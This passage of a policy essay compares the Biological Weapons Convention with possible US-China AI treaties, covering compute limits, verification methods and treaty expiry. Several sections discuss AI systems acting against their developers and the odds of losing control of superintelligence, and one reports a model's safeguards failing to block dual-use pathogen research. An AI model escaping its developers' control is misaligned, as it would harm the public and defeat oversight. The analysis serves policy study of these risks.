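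Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, makes a broader historical objection in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He finds that Washington and Moscow limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal, or when one had concluded that it could not win. The Soviet Union accepted unfavourable terms on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 because Mikhail Gorbachev thought his country could no longer afford the arms race. No trailing power has accepted limits on a critical technology while it still believed it could overtake the leader. McGuire says that China still believes this about AI, though he puts American companies six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones.

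The Biological Weapons Convention is no precedent for a trailing power giving up a technology that it expects to decide the contest. American officials thought germ weapons were of little use, and the Soviet Union secretly kept its own.

McGuire's proposal to convince China that it cannot catch up could backfire. Nathan Paxton, a biosecurity specialist, warns in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* that China may feel threatened if the United States shuts it out of a technology that prominent Americans say could end humanity. He adds that suspicion in one area spreads to others, so China might also come to doubt American intentions about biological weapons.

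### Scientists, companies and stigma

AI researchers have the standing to warn governments. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that diplomats need researchers' help, because nobody has yet properly defined the dangers of military AI or worked out how to measure them. But Meselson was a professor criticising a government programme, while many leading AI researchers work for the companies whose products a treaty would limit. They know the technology better than any outsider, but other governments have reason to question their motives.

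Seth Center led the American side in talks on AI with China in 2024. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he says China's leaders may conclude that American companies' warnings apply to Chinese models too. But they may also see a chance to sell those models around the world while Americans argue about slowing down.

Advanced AI is also harder to renounce because private companies build it. Nixon could end the germ programme with a memorandum because the government owned it. A president who wanted to renounce advanced AI would have to stop those companies against the wishes of their investors and customers.

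Stigma can form before a technology is widely used, or even before it exists. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them, and biologists condemned mirror life before anyone could make it. These cases weaken the objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist." Superintelligence is harder to define than a blinding laser, which is a separate objection to a ban.

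Tegmark told Meselson that anyone at MIT who tried to make biological weapons would struggle to recruit even one biology student. He thought a similar stigma against autonomous weapons could be powerful even without perfect verification. A stigma against advanced AI would have to overcome people's everyday experience of AI as a useful product. Using AI to spread disease is already disgraceful because spreading disease by any means is, but building a more capable model carries no such stigma, and computer scientists compete for jobs doing it.

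### Misuse and loss of control

A person may use an AI system to do harm, or the system may itself act against its developers' wishes. An article in Persuasion that calls for a moratorium on superintelligence argues that export controls and pre-release tests fall far short of addressing the second danger. The BWC is also a poor guide to it, because the treaty's prohibitions depend on a state's intent, and a company with good intentions could still lose control of its system. Mirror life is a closer parallel, since a mirror organism could spread regardless of what its makers intended.

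Advocates of a treaty see this danger as a reason for rivals to cooperate. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner is better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes.

This argument depends on how likely a loss of control is and how its harm compares with the gain from winning. Suppose that whoever first builds superintelligence gains W if it keeps control, and that losing control, which has probability p, harms every country by C. If a government's rival has stopped, the government can expect (1 − p)W − pC from carrying on alone, which is negative when p is greater than W/(W + C). If the harm would be nine times the gain, the government should stop once it thinks the chance of losing control is above one in ten.

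Stopping the development of advanced AI protects a government only if its rival stops too. A government that stops alone still faces the danger from the rival's system, and it loses the contest if the rival keeps control of that system. Even two governments that feared this danger would therefore each want evidence that the other had stopped, though neither would have much reason to cheat.

People disagree enormously about the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Tegmark put the chance that humans lose control of superintelligence at over 90 percent if governments do not regulate it. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, put the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark also argued that China's leaders would never let a company build something that might overthrow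 them. His evidence was partly second-hand, a story from Elon Musk about worried officials in Beijing. Center reports that Chinese leaders now speak a little more openly about AI's risks, but this falls short of agreeing to stop.

### One model and two purposes

A purpose-based rule for AI would work like the BWC's general purpose criterion, allowing any model but forbidding hostile uses. Suppose a company runs a general-purpose model that can reason about viruses. The rule would let a vaccine institute use it to help weaken a virus, but would forbid a weapons laboratory posing as a similar institute from using the same model to help make the virus more dangerous.

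An inspector at the company's data centre would see the same chips and the same trained model in both cases, and power use would not distinguish them. If the company kept records and agreed to share them, the inspector could read what each customer had asked. But many of the questions would be similar, and the weapons laboratory would describe its work as vaccine research.

Paxton reports a real case of this difficulty. Anthropic's safeguards did not block a user whose research could have contributed to a weapon, because the work was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening a pathogen. The company judged intent by combining technical signs, such as whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, with the user's country, the credibility of the institution and any attempt to hide an identity or location. Governments have long used similar clues to judge suspicious laboratories, with mixed results.

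The inspector would also lose the most useful clue under the BWC, which is quantity. No amount of computing is suspicious in itself the way a tonne of plague bacteria is, since the weapons laboratory might use the model for a few hours while a bank uses it all year. The inspector could learn slightly more from the type of model, because an organisation with no medical work would have to explain why it had trained one specially on dangerous viruses.

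A purpose-based rule would have to rely on companies to check their customers and keep records, much as DNA suppliers do. It would hardly work for models that people can download and run privately. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

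### Limits on capability or computing power

A treaty could instead limit what models can do, or how much computing power developers use to train them.

| Basis of the rule | What it forbids | What an inspector could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hostile use of any model | Customers and records, if the company keeps them | Peaceful and hostile requests look alike, and a well-meaning developer can still lose control |
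| Capability | Models that can do specified dangerous things | Results of tests on the model | Nobody has a reliable definition that developers could not get around |
| Computing power | Training runs above a set size | Chips, electricity use and training records | Better methods produce more capable models from the same computing power |

Ball's main objection to banning superintelligence was that any legal definition would also cover systems people want, such as one that had largely solved mathematics and was speeding up other sciences. Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms that society will not accept, and each developer would have to show that its system was unlikely to cause them, as drug companies must for their drugs. This would put the burden on the developer, much as the BWC's phrase "no justification" puts it on whoever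 holds a biological agent or toxin. Ball replied that aviation regulators certify specific facts about parts of an aircraft, whereas nobody can prove that a general system will never do harm. He also feared that the regulator would block useful systems because they threatened jobs.

Limits on computing power avoid most of this argument because computing power can be measured as a number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would stop anyone from training a model on that scale again, though people could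 keep using existing ones.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, together they would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but would take about four years to reach the threshold for the ban. Any important secret project would therefore need many more chips.

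The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, track new chips from the factory and use sanctions or export controls against states that refused to join. Members would disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, because better methods would otherwise make the limit on computing power less effective. The research ban is the least convincing part of the plan because it would be hard to police. A new training method may begin as an idea in somebody's head, and even the BWC does not cover research.

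They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They still prefer the treaty to a race that might end in extinction, so their case again depends largely on the probability of losing control.

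### What inspectors could verify

Computing power is easier to inspect than germs in one important way. A laboratory can regrow germs from a tiny sample, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Only a few manufacturers supply those chips, and running so many together uses a great deal of electricity.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what inspectors would have to establish. They would need to confirm that each declared data centre was doing what its owner claimed, and that nobody was hiding other large groups of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

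- security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips had done;
- devices on the cables between chips, which could compare the data passing through with the declared work;
- sensors that measure power use or other physical signs, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

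Governments could begin using the last three fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The first three need hardware and software that engineers have not finished or tested, and until then a cheat could probably evade them.

Meselson told Tegmark that verification does not require inspectors to find everything, as long as they have a good chance of finding one violation and the penalty is heavy. For AI, a single whistleblower could reveal a secret data centre, but a heavy penalty is less certain, given how little governments did about gas attacks by Iraq and Syria.

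These methods are also much better at checking how a model was trained than what people do with it later. A finished model fits on a portable drive and needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so in that respect it resembles the tiny sample of germs. Inspectors also cannot determine how dangerous a model is by measuring computing power. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but no test of an AI model gives an answer that experts would accept as readily.

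### When the limits should end

The BWC has no time limit and hardly needs one, because no government openly wants germ weapons back. But many people would want a limit on AI lifted as soon as developers could proceed safely. In July 2026, Finke compared the BWC with seven other treaties or treaty regimes and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose.

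Finke proposes a five-year agreement that would limit computing power while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far. The short notice would let members respond if a state outside the treaty began to catch up.

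An expiry date could make joining less risky, but it would also encourage companies to prepare for the day the limit ended. Finke notes that a limit on dangerous capabilities might not need relaxing, since it would target the danger directly. He still prefers a limit on computing power for now because inspectors can verify it more easily.

### What agreement would require

*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Lewis thinks governments would first have to see the threat the same way, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then agree that they needed to act. They would also have to keep the number of participants small. He sees little sign of this. China seems to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing, and might join talks mainly to slow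 the United States down.

The BWC did not meet the first of these conditions, since no biological crisis preceded it. The American government accepted it partly because it thought biological weapons had little value. States can therefore agree to give up a weapon without shared fear if they think it has little value. AI's value is high, so Lewis is probably right that an agreement on AI would need shared fear. The BWC better supports his point about numbers, because American and Soviet diplomats settled the common text between them.

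Lewis is less reliable on the history of biological weapons. He writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. He leaves out Japan's attacks on China, and the weapon that killed people on the Tokyo subway was sarin, a chemical weapon. The omission matters to his argument that biological weapons are too unpredictable to use and that AI does not change this, because Japan's commanders continued their attacks even after infecting their own troops.

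Lewis also disagrees with Fujimoto and Benz about who should take part in negotiations. He wants to keep companies and other private participants from negotiating as equals with states, because he fears the talks would otherwise turn into seminars. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead the technical work. The chemical weapons talks suggest a compromise, since governments made the decisions while industry helped design inspections it could accept in its factories.

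Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest that governments could try confidence-building measures sooner. The American and Chinese governments took such a step in September 2026, when they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with no verification or enforcement. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal a secret project, just as the BWC's yearly forms did not reveal the secret Soviet program.
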